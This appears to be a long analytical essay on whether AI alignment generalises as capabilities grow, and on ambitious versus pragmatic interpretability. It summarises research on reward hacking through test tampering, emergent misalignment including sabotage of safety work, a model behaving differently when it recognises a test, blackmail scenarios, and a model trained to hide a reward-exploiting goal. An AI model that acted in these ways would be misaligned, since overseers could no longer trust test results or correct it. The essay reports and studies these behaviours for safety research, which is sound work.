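Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, so he invents a designer called Ev. She gives early humans sensible drives, such as a liking for sweet food, and checks in ancient Africa that they behave as she intended. She then leaves, and when she returns 100,000 years later she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception. The drives haven't changed, but people have invented ways to satisfy or override them that she never considered.

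Unlike Ev, AI developers don't have to go away for 100,000 years. If people take part in almost every step, they can give feedback on each new option as it comes up, and the argument that alignment reaches further looks strong. If a system works alone for months, many new options may come up before anyone checks, and its developers are closer to Ev's position. A funder can find out how much a particular project's system learns between human checks, so this is a more useful guide than a general view on which side is right.

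Byrnes leans towards pessimism. He expects that people will eventually build systems that learn on their own, and he thinks anyone counting on AI to take over most alignment research is already assuming such systems. He considers it an open question whether good motives would survive that learning. In early 2025 he judged that publicly available models did not learn this way to any significant degree, but anyone relying on that judgement now would need to reassess it.

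A reader replied that performance improves slowly as developers add computing power, so each generation of models will be only a little more capable than the last, and methods that work on one should mostly work on the next. Byrnes answered that ability can also grow through learning alone. Human brains are much the same as they were 100,000 years ago, yet people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons.

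### When bad behaviour spreads

Researchers can partly measure how well behavioural training carries over to new situations by training current models in some situations and testing them in others. The clearest early effects came from teaching models to misbehave. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these experiments. Models trained to write insecure code also began to give harmful advice and deceive people on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

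*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studies reward hacking, a fault that can arise without anyone intending it. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the tests that a program is supposed to pass. As Jagadeesh and colleagues describe the experiment, the researchers first trained models on factual information about such tricks, then used reinforcement learning on tasks where the tricks worked. The models reliably learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, they began to misbehave in other ways, including what amounted to attempts to sabotage safety work.

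This supports the worry that training for results can damage alignment well outside the tasks involved, since sabotage of safety research has little in common with cheating at coding exercises. The mechanism differs somewhat from Soares's. He expects good behaviour to fail because training never reached the situations that matter, whereas here training rewarded bad behaviour directly and the damage showed up in tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues also reduced the spread with a form of inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly tell a model to misbehave during training, which makes it less likely to misbehave later when nobody tells it to.

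### When good behaviour spreads

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good behaviour can spread in the same way. They listed fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, and had a language model generate difficult conversations that called for these traits in twelve fields. One conversation might be about managing withdrawal from a medicine, and another about a risky update to a machine's software. Each came with its own criteria for a good answer.

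The researchers then trained two copies of a model with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. One copy trained only on standard material. For the other, they replaced 5 per cent of that material with the new conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits. On fresh conversations of the same kind, this second copy scored 0.607 and the standard copy scored 0.406.

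The more interesting results come from 53 tests that other people, or other teams at OpenAI, built separately. The model with the extra training did better on 44 of them, and its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers counted 30 clear improvements and three clear declines.

Another experiment made the training much less similar to the tests. The researchers drew all of the special 5 per cent from conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests, most clearly on a set of coding problems where a program can pass only by cheating. Its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On a general measure of misalignment, the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

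The researchers also tested less flattering explanations for the improvement. It vanished when they kept the same conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness, so the unusual material alone did not explain it. The specially trained model did refuse more often than the standard one, in 23.9 per cent of the alignment tests against 13.2 per cent, and in 2.7 per cent of everyday chats against 1.5 per cent. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when they compared only the cases in which neither model refused.

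Another possibility is that the model had become better at recognising tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests use real conversations with the company's products, which are harder to tell apart from normal use. The model improved on 14 of those, though by an average of only 3.6 points. The gain may be smaller because some of the overall improvement came from recognising tests, or because there was less to improve. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out test recognition.

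The researchers next tried to undo the good behaviour by telling both models to play a medical adviser who gives misleading guidance. The standard model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the specially trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. In a separate trial, the researchers trained models to give bad medical advice and checked whether their behaviour worsened in other areas. The specially trained model lost 0.08 points on the general misalignment measure, while a comparison model lost 0.36. However, the comparison model had not been through any reinforcement learning, so the specially trained model's resistance might come from having a lot of reinforcement learning of any kind.

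These results are the best recent evidence that alignment can generalise. Good behaviour carried over to new subjects, new formats and new kinds of wrongdoing, and the model's science and programming scores also rose. Jagadeesh and colleagues concede that the tests may differ less from the training than they appear to, because honesty with a patient and honesty about a coding problem could draw on the same underlying tendency. They think this is why the method works. It also means that the training might do little to prevent failures that don't depend on that tendency.

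### When reading about good behaviour is not enough

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested a cheaper approach. Language models learn from text that includes many stories about dangerous AI, and some researchers suspect that models learn to expect AI systems to behave that way. If so, developers could add stories about AI that behaves well during midtraining, a stage between the first training on a huge body of text and the later reinforcement learning.

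The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The first copy trained on 230,000 invented documents in which an AI makes the right choice, such as telling its operators about a risk. The second trained on 230,000 documents in which the AI makes the wrong choice, and the third trained on neither set. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. They received no safety training that could have blurred the comparison, and they came out about equally capable.

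On multiple-choice questions close to the training documents, the models ranked in the expected order, with the one trained on the good stories scoring highest. The differences were smaller on questions from a textbook. In realistic conversations, the two models trained on stories mostly scored about the same as each other, and at least as well as the model trained without stories. On tests that required carrying out a task, including impossible coding problems, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

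Good behaviour faded with distance here, as the generalisation claim predicts. But the bad stories lost their effect too, which suggests that this training was a weak way of changing a model in either direction. The models' scores on all but one of the conversation tests also rose during the later reinforcement learning, although that training was aimed at ability. We would not expect this if gains in ability wore away good behaviour.

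OpenAI notes that the researchers tried only one type of document at one point in training, and may have used too few documents. They also didn't check whether the models recognised the tests. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this version of the method than against behavioural training in general.

Anthropic researchers had more success with documents in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026). According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, training a model on explanations of why certain behaviour is desirable improved its results on alignment tests outside its training more than training it only on examples of the behaviour. Some of the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging because OpenAI's effect largely disappeared at that stage. It isn't obvious why the results differed. Including reasons can't be the whole explanation, because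 OpenAI's stories also explained why the AI chose as it did. Kutasov and colleagues' result favours the view that alignment can generalise, but the generalisation was modest, from written explanations to new tests of the same model's behaviour.

### What a clean record can establish

Suppose evaluators run 3,000 independent trials and the system never fails. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent, so the evaluators can say with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails at most about once in a thousand trials.

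An upper bound of one failure in a thousand requests may be good enough for a system that recommends films. If a system handles a million requests a day, the same bound allows a thousand failures daily. Evaluators would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million, and even that may be too weak for an action that could do permanent damage.

The trials also have to be independent. If evaluators write three scenarios and produce a thousand slight variations of each, the system may respond the same way to all the variations of a scenario. The evaluators would then learn about as much as from three trials, and three trials without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 63 per cent.

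Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a formal version of this kind of guarantee. Besides estimating how well success on training requirements carries over, they offer a simpler certificate that a system earns by passing every requirement the evaluators draw. The evaluators choose ε, the share of requirements they will allow to be badly violated; γ, how far over the limit counts as bad; and δ, the risk they accept of passing a system that should fail. They then draw 2 log(1/δ)/ε requirements at random and test each on log(2)/(2γ²) fresh examples, where log is the natural logarithm.

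With ε at 0.1 per cent, γ at 0.1 and δ at 5 per cent, the evaluators need 5,992 requirements with 35 examples each, or about 210,000 tests. About 3,000 requirements would be enough if the examples always caught a bad violation, but 35 examples guarantee only an even chance of catching each one, so the evaluators need roughly twice as many.

The theorem assumes that every loss, which measures how badly the system does, lies between 0 and 1. Developers have to finish the system before the evaluators draw the requirements, and the evaluators have to draw them independently from the collection they want to make a claim about. If the developers use the results to improve the system, they need a new evaluation. If these conditions hold, a bad system has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, so a company that kept submitting bad systems could eventually get one through. The certificate doesn't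 mean that a system which passes has a 95 per cent probability of being good.

Like the estimate, the certificate covers only the chosen collection. Evaluators can weight rare dangers heavily, for example by testing a self-driving car mostly on hazards that drivers seldom meet, but they have to think of those dangers first. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could help invent requirements, but warn that it might share the blind spots of the system under test.

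### Claude Sonnet 4.5

A system can also fall outside the collection by behaving differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic encountered this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The *System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, describes a substantially better safety profile than earlier Claude models. For example, the model responded harmlessly to 99.29 per cent of clearly harmful requests, compared with 98.22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

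But the model often recognised that it was being tested. Apollo Research, one of the outside organisations that examined it, reported low rates of deception but could not rule out that these were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025).

Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model for the cause. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that they gave it a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail, and found internal patterns that seemed to represent the situation as artificial. They suppressed these patterns by steering, which means altering the network's internal numbers while it runs. The model then remarked much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

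According to a second-hand summary that circulates among alignment researchers, the misalignment rate was 0 per cent in the ordinary tests and roughly 8 per cent when the model's recognition that it was being tested was partly suppressed. The exact figures deserve some caution, but they show why more trials wouldn't have helped. At a failure rate of 8 per cent, 36 independent trials that the model didn't recognise as tests would have a 95 per cent chance of showing at least one failure. If it recognised every trial, 3,000 of them could show no failures, and evaluators who treated them as representative of normal use would put the failure rate below 0.1 per cent, about eighty times too low.

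Transformer adds that the model was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models even when its recognition of tests was suppressed, so these results don't show that it was secretly hostile. Steering also changes the model being tested, so the rate in normal use may not be 8 per cent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, notes that the model also improved in some tests that looked just like ordinary use, where it could not have known it was being tested. He thinks recognition of tests had some effect in many places but was not the main reason for the better results.

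The problem also appeared in a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic explains why it withheld the full results of one set of tests. The tests used many similar variants of three scenarios, in which a model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model often said that it thought these were tests, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised them when it didn't say so. The company therefore did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real emergency.

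### Setting the discount

OpenAI compared three models of about equal ability, and Jagadeesh and colleagues gave both of their main models the same amount of computation. These controls are the right way to isolate the effect of alignment training, but they limit what the experiments can contribute to this dispute. The generalisation claim is about what happens to good behaviour as abilities grow, and the experiments mostly tested whether such behaviour carries over from one subject to another.

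The closest thing to a direct comparison is a side result from Jagadeesh and colleagues, who scored models that OpenAI had already released and found that the beneficial traits had grown steadily stronger from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.5 Thinking. Ability and good behaviour have so far improved together, which counts somewhat against the gradual version of the claim. This isn't decisive, because developers were also changing their alignment training over that period. Willingness to accept correction, one of the traits Soares most expects a capable system to lose, was still among the weaker traits of recent models.

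Good test results need hardly any discount as evidence of how the same system will behave in the same kind of use. If a company tests a customer-service assistant on a random sample of real conversations, changes nothing afterwards, and can correct the occasional mistake, the generalisation claim gives it no special reason to distrust the result. The company only needs to allow for ordinary statistical uncertainty.

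A small discount is reasonable for the next version of that assistant if it is slightly more capable and people still supervise most of what it learns. The case for a small discount would be stronger if the good behaviour had already lasted through further training and carried over to subjects that the alignment training left out. Pope's proposed experiments would help most, because developers would repeatedly combine an alignment method with a new source of ability and see whether the method keeps working, which is the point in dispute.

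A funder is justified in heavily discounting behavioural training, even after a system has passed thousands of tests, if the system will work alone for months, build up its own knowledge and gain access to things it never had in training. The discount should grow if the system can recognise the tests, if the tests are variations on a few scenarios, or if nobody could reverse the first serious failure. Behavioural training still has some value for such a system, but a funder shouldn't accept a good test score as the main reason to think the system is safe.

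The experiments provide very little evidence for or against the strong version. Soares expects alignment scores to improve before the turn, so the gains that Jagadeesh and colleagues report don't contradict him, and the failures that MacDiarmid and colleagues found don't confirm that a sudden leap is coming. Byrnes likewise told a reader that watching models that haven't yet made the turn can't settle the matter. A more direct test would let a system learn on its own for a long time and track its abilities and behaviour throughout. But if the strong version is right, that test would become informative only once the system could do serious harm.

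## Choosing interpretability, and which kind

Behavioural tests can't distinguish a customer-service system that aims to help customers from one that aims for high ratings until the two aims conflict. Someone who accepts the generalisation claim expects the conflict to arise once the system is capable enough to exploit it, when it may be too late to test. But the two systems must differ in their internal computations, so a researcher who could read those computations might find the difference earlier.

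Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give a similar reason for studying how networks work. They argue that feedback training and adversarial testing are unreliable against deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training because doing so serves some other goal. They also say it isn't clear that current interpretability methods can handle the failures that behavioural methods miss. So someone who believes the claim has a strong reason to want tools that can, but still has to ask whether any existing research could produce them.

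### Soares's three conditions

Soares thinks interpretability would solve the problem of the sharp left turn only if it succeeded so wildly that all of these were true:

- The tools still work on fairly difficult concepts in a system that has gone through the turn.
- The system's architecture turns out to be especially easy to aim at a concept of the developers' choosing.
- The tools give developers such a deep understanding of the system that they can use it to do the aiming.

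His brain-scanning analogy illustrates the condition about tools. A probe that detects "this email is a test" in today's models may find nothing in a system that represents its situation using concepts people have no words for.

Interpretability research can't make a network meet the condition on architecture. A network might store its goal in one place, where developers could replace it, or it might have many drives spread through all its weights, with no single goal to replace. Better tools would help developers find out which kind of network they had, but wouldn't turn one kind into the other.

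The last condition is that developers can change a mind as well as read it. A doctor may be able to see on a scan that a patient is thinking about food without being able to give the patient a lasting wish to eat less. Developers would have to learn to make such changes in an alien mind, and quickly, because Soares expects them to have little time once such a system exists.

Soares is sceptical of all three and thinks most people in the field are aiming at much easier targets, but he "full-throatedly" endorses more work on interpretability. He expects it to make some other plan work better, for example by letting developers check whether a new method of aiming a system had succeeded. His colleague Rob Bensinger goes further and considers our poor understanding of AI systems the field's main bottleneck. Soares would also count interpretability as a real attempt on the central problem if some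 researchers aimed to address the turn, even if he had little hope for their programme.

He supports interpretability research, but he fears that people will use what it teaches them about networks to build more capable ones long before the tools are good enough to deal with the turn. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he encourages researchers to keep findings private if they could significantly advance capabilities. Researchers could still share them within a network of people from different organisations who had committed not to use them that way. He accepts that secrecy would slow the research. A funder who shares his worry could ask applicants how they would decide what to publish.

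Interpretability researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. Some want a full explanation of how a network works, which is called ambitious interpretability, while others want partial insight that solves a given task, which is called pragmatic interpretability. Late in 2025, researchers at OpenAI published a new method for the ambitious kind, and a team at Google DeepMind explained why it had switched to the pragmatic kind.

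### Weight-sparse transformers

Neural networks are hard to interpret partly because a single neuron may respond to many unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, where a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons that also help represent others.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent the tangle instead of undoing it afterwards. They trained transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, to work with nearly all their weights at zero. A zero weight is effectively a missing connection, so each neuron had only a few incoming and outgoing connections. Training started with all the connections in place. After each adjustment, the training program reset all but the largest weights in every block to zero, keeping fewer as training went on.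 In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

The models learned from Python code, and the researchers tested them on twenty simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task to a set standard with everything else frozen at its average value. The surviving neurons and connections are the circuit for that task.

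The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes, which are neurons or similar small components, and 9 connections. One neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. Later in the network is an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. It uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the end of the text. The model then produces the matching mark.

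A circuit for counting brackets is more revealing. Python lists can contain other lists, so the model has to output one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. The circuit detects every opening bracket and averages this signal over all the text so far. If the average is high enough, the model outputs two closing brackets. This showed the researchers two ways to cause errors, and both worked. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment raises the average, so the model closes a simple list twice. A very long list lowers the average, so the model closes a nested list only once.

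This is a small example of what someone who believes the generalisation claim wants from interpretability. A model that had passed every test on short lists would still fail on long ones, and the researchers could predict this from the mechanism.

To measure the benefit, the researchers compared a sparse model with an ordinary, dense one that predicted code about equally well. At any given level of performance on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections. The circuits were necessary as well as sufficient, because the model did badly when the researchers disabled only the circuit.

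Among models with the same total number of weights, the sparser ones had simpler circuits but predicted code less well. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both circuit simplicity and prediction, probably because the nonzero weights could then be arranged in more ways. Specifying which *k* of *N* weights are nonzero takes roughly *k* log *N* bits, which grows with *N*. But the researchers struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

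That is a long way from a frontier model. Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to catch up. They hope instead to build a series of readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and learn from them what to look for in larger ones. Interpreting each circuit by hand took about a day's work, even though they had picked tasks that looked simple. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex things in ways that no simple description can capture.

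They also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model to match the computations of a finished dense model, along with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal values. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers, so this is an early result. But it suggests that researchers could study a frontier model with less compute by training a bridged sparse model on a narrow range of situations, such as those involving deception.

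*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights rather than whole circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have explanations of their own, far more than in dense models. This makes it less likely that readable circuits resulted from choosing easy tasks, but it doesn't reduce the compute that sparse models need.

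### Gao's case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao gives two reasons for aiming at a full explanation of a model. First, several hypotheses sometimes predict the same behaviour, so testing behaviour may not show whether a model is scheming. Second, a full explanation can reveal mistakes that such tests miss. He compares testing behaviour to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs, which gives a few clues at a time and can mislead. A full explanation is more like a debugger, which lets the programmer stop the program and look at everything, and often exposes wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know about.

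His other reason, which is close to Soares's concern, is that highly capable systems will probably look very different from current models, so researchers need knowledge that applies to both. If developers know why an alignment method works, rather than only knowing from trial and error that it does, they have a better idea of which changes would break it.

People might expect research with such a distant goal to get little empirical feedback. Gao thinks it gets surprisingly good feedback, and describes two ways to measure progress:

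- **Explanations of neurons.** Researchers write down when a neuron should be active, simulate it from the description, and put the simulated values into the model. If the description is right, the model should perform as well as before.
- **Explanations of circuits.** Researchers replace the internal values that their explanation treats as irrelevant. If the model gets worse, they have missed something. The strictest version of this test is called causal scrubbing.

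Gao and others use weaker tests than the strongest they can think of, because every existing method scores exactly zero on those. Gao takes this as a sign that researchers have plenty of room to improve and aren't about to run out of measures. He thinks the obstacle is that nobody wants to publish a more rigorous result that looks no more impressive than an earlier one.

He points to progress since 2022, when researchers explained a simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each containing 64 channels. Gao's team explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao admits that the comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the earlier researchers were explaining an existing model, while his team trained new ones to be readable.

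The feedback shows whether an explanation is right for the small model the researchers are studying. It is much weaker evidence that the explanation will help with a far more capable system, and the work's value to someone who expects a sharp turn depends on whether it will.

A commenter on Gao's post doubted that anyone could fully understand a large AI system, since no person can hold all its detail in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. If Gao would settle for answers that are merely more reliable, the commenter couldn't see how his approach differed from the pragmatic one. The commenter still wanted others to pursue Gao's approach, partly because it seemed more likely to apply to very different systems.

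Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether each explanation might hold for only one region of the data, with no single explanation that holds everywhere. If so, interpretability would face the generalisation problem too. An explanation of how neurons close quotation marks doesn't cover what the same neurons do elsewhere. When Gao and colleagues checked the quotation circuit against all their training data, some of its nodes kept exactly one meaning and others did not. The situations that worry Soares lie outside the training data, so this check would not include them.

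### Why the DeepMind team changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim at reverse-engineering whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains why the team stopped. Its main example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool the team spent much of 2024 on.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to untangle the internal values of an existing one. It takes the list of numbers *x* at some point in the model and approximates it as

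*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is an entry in a large dictionary that the autoencoder learns, and each *f* measures how strongly that entry is present. Training keeps nearly all the *f*s at zero while making the approximation as close as possible. Researchers hope that each entry will then correspond to something a person can recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

The team hoped this would turn any internal state into a readable list of concepts, which would have made much of interpretability easier. For a while they judged progress by the approximation error at a given level of sparsity. They found designs that reduced the error, but they couldn't say what a particular error meant or how small it had to be. They now think they would have learned more, and faster, by using the tool on tasks.

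One such job was to build better probes. The team predicted that a probe using a few dictionary entries would work better on unfamiliar data, because it would rely on real concepts instead of coincidences in its training examples. The prediction was mostly wrong. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model.

Sparse autoencoders did better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Researchers used them to discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place, and that models sometimes plan ahead without stating the plan. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are powerful tools for discovery, but that someone who already knows what to study is better off collecting examples of it. To suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested, Anthropic needed only a steering direction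 from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

The disappointing probe results are the part of the team's account that should most concern anyone who believes the generalisation claim. Cleaner concepts were supposed to help most on data unlike the training examples, which is where a believer most needs help. But the results concern only one tool, sparse autoencoders, which leave a persistent error and so never gave the kind of full explanation Gao has in mind.

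The team had other reasons to change. Current models show behaviour worth studying directly, such as scheming and recognising when they are being tested, and researchers can deliberately train such behaviour into a model. Older techniques struggle with long chains of reasoning and with models that use tools. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret. The team also saw no sign that models designed to be readable would become cheap enough for frontier use.

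The team also wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and takes seriously the possibility that human-level AI will arrive in two to five. Its members now start from a safety problem, choose a proxy task for it, and try the simplest method first. They still regard ambitious interpretability as one reasonable bet among several, but want people to judge it by its results on these tasks.

### The hidden-objective audit

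The team's example of a task that tests understanding is an experiment that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025. They first trained a model to have a hidden objective, which was to do well with the reward models that score answers in training, even when this made its answers worse for the user. The model learned that reward models have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to answers that recommend bottled water. It also learned to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

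Four teams of researchers who didn't know the objective then tried to find it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The team that failed could only talk to the model.

This is good evidence that access to more than a model's answers can help auditors find a goal it conceals. It is weaker evidence for interpretability itself, because the successful teams could also search the training data. People had also invented the objective and could recognise it. A goal that arose by accident and had no convenient description would be harder to find.

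### Reading the concepts of a more capable system

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, returned to the same model with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. At each layer of a network, they calculate how a small change in the internal values there would alter the network's final values, at that point in the text and later. They average this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix

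*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer)

Multiplying a model's internal state by *J* and converting the result into words in the usual way gives a ranked list of words the state disposes the model to say. These words may or may not appear in its answer.

In the model with the hidden objective, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words just before the model answered, even for questions as neutral as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective. The logit lens, an older and simpler tool, did not show either word in the model with the objective. But the researchers already knew which words to count, unlike Marks and colleagues' teams.

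They also tested whether the words they found affect behaviour. In a scenario designed to elicit blackmail from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on. When the researchers removed the internal directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. So the lens had picked out something the model was using, although the model still refused in most runs and gave ethical reasons.

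The lens detects some dispositions only where they are active. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained to cheat at coding tasks, and found words like "fake" and "secretly" as the model began to answer innocent requests for code. Later safety training weakened the signal without removing it. The lens showed nothing on subjects other than coding. If a system's bad goals became active only after it gained new abilities, a similar inspection beforehand might also show nothing.

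Soares's condition about difficult concepts raises another problem. The basic lens describes a state in single words or word fragments from the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues can extend it to phrases, but there might be no phrase for concepts a system had invented itself. The researchers also don't claim that all scheming would pass through the part of the network they can read. They think well-practised misbehaviour might run automatically, outside that part.

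*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more hopeful finding. It compared how different models represent values such as those in Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. When one model represented two values similarly, the others tended to as well, and these patterns of similarity had an average correlation of 0.84 between models. If unrelated models form the same concepts, a tool that reads those concepts in one model is more likely to work in another. But all of the models had at most 32 billion weights and had learned from human writing, so the agreement may not extend to a system that has moved beyond what people have written.

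### From reading to aiming

Liu and colleagues' main experiment was closer to the generalisation claim. They wanted to predict, before training a model on one value, how the training would change its behaviour on others. These effects aren't obvious from the values' descriptions. They cite earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

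They started with four open models and 66 values, trained a separate copy of a model on each value, and tested the copies on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. Suppose a model follows some other value with score *a* before the training and *a*′ after it. If the score rises, the effect is (*a*′ − *a*)/(1 − *a*), the share of the gap between *a* and 1 that the training closed. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, is an effect of 0.5. If the score falls, the effect is (*a*′ − *a*)/*a*, which reaches −1 when the model stops following the value.

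The researchers then checked whether values with similar representations affected each other more in training. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted these effects, with a correlation of 0.05. The best methods compared the models' internal activity when applying the values to particular cases, and reached 0.45. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value can affect a second more than the second affects the first.

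Internal measurements therefore contained information, missing from the descriptions, about how alignment would generalise. A correlation of 0.45 would still leave a developer with many wrong forecasts. The predictions also concern how training on one value affects others in the same model, whereas Soares worries about what happens to all of a model's values when its abilities leap, which the experiment didn't test.

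Gurnee and colleagues came closer to using what they had learned about a model's internals to direct its behavior. Their theory is that a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say. If so, training it to say something when asked should also change how it thinks when nobody asks. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks from ten thousand prompts and asked it to reflect on its principles. They trained it only on the reflections, which drew on Anthropic's constitution. Afterwards it behaved better on ordinary tasks, even without the interruption. When the researchers removed the new representations of words such as "honest" and "integrity", most of the improvement disappeared.

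This modestly supports the idea that understanding a system can help people direct it. The method still rewards particular outputs, so it is partly a behavioural technique, and a believer has reason to discount those. The researchers used their understanding to choose which outputs to train and to check why the training worked. To meet Soares's condition, they would have to do the same in a system whose reasoning no longer resembled anything they had studied.

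### How each kind does under the strong and gradual versions

| | Ambitious interpretability | Pragmatic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| **Tools work on difficult concepts after the turn** | A general theory might still apply, but so far the evidence comes from small models and simple tasks | Tools work on some concepts in frontier models, nearly all of which people can already name |
| **The system is easy to aim** | Weight-sparse training changes the network, but to make it readable | Researchers take the architecture as they find it |
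| **Understanding is deep enough to aim the system** | Researchers can predict failures in a bracket-counting circuit | Researchers can partly shift a model's behaviour with incomplete understanding |

Pragmatic interpretability is the better choice if capabilities outrun alignment gradually. It already helps developers inspect the models they release, and they can retest each tool on the next model, which will be only somewhat more capable. If a probe no longer finds a planted goal, they know it has stopped working and still have time to replace it.

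That process depends on a continuity between current and future models that the strong version of the claim rules out. The DeepMind team chooses its tasks because today's models are the best available stand-ins for future ones. If abilities leap and the system starts to think in new ways, success on the stand-ins may be weak evidence about the system that matters, and the developers may get no second attempt. The team's preference for simple methods makes this worse, since someone who finds a useful steering direction without knowing why it works can't predict when it will stop working.

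Developers could also weaken the tools by relying on them. One reader of Gao's post pointed out that training a system against what a tool detects rewards the system for evading detection. Choosing between finished models based on what the tool detects has a similar but slower effect. The reader expected full understanding to be harder to evade, because developers could find and correct the cause of the bad behaviour rather than just suppress the sign of it.

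So someone who believes the strong version has a better reason to back ambitious interpretability, but would be backing it for what it might become. Gao's nearer goal is a fully readable version of GPT-1, a 2018 model, which he thinks would teach researchers how to make a readable GPT-2. If dangerous systems are two to five years away, that work would have to go far faster. AI systems might do much of it, and Gao and colleagues think sparse circuits would give automated researchers simpler pieces to work with. Developers would then need to trust those systems' explanations of other systems, which is the difficulty Soares raised about the reporter in eliciting latent knowledge.

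A funder can ask each kind of team for evidence about the weak point in its case. An ambitious team should be able to use its explanations to predict failures on inputs far from the ones it studied, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists, and should attempt this on behaviour that involves goals. A pragmatic team should test a tool that works on one model, without readjusting it, on a much more capable model with a different architecture. Pope expects new architectures to break interpretability methods more readily than they break feedback training, and repeated tests would show whether he is right.

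Neither kind of team is likely to learn from such trials whether a highly capable system would be easy to aim. That depends on what a goal is inside such a system, and whether developers could find it in one place and change it. Researchers can look for goals in existing networks, but those networks may not yet have goals in the sense that worries Soares.

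## Choosing agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations want a theory that would also apply to systems nobody has built yet, whereas interpretability researchers can only study networks that exist. This aim appeals to people who accept the generalisation claim, because they expect the systems that matter most to differ from anything available to study today.

In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), Altair compares the aim of agent foundations with two older successes. Newton's laws let people answer questions about moving objects, and the mathematical definition of computation showed what computers can and can't do. He hopes for a similar account of agents. Some of his colleagues ask what an ideal agent should do or which systems count as agents, while others look for designs that are safe or limited in principle.

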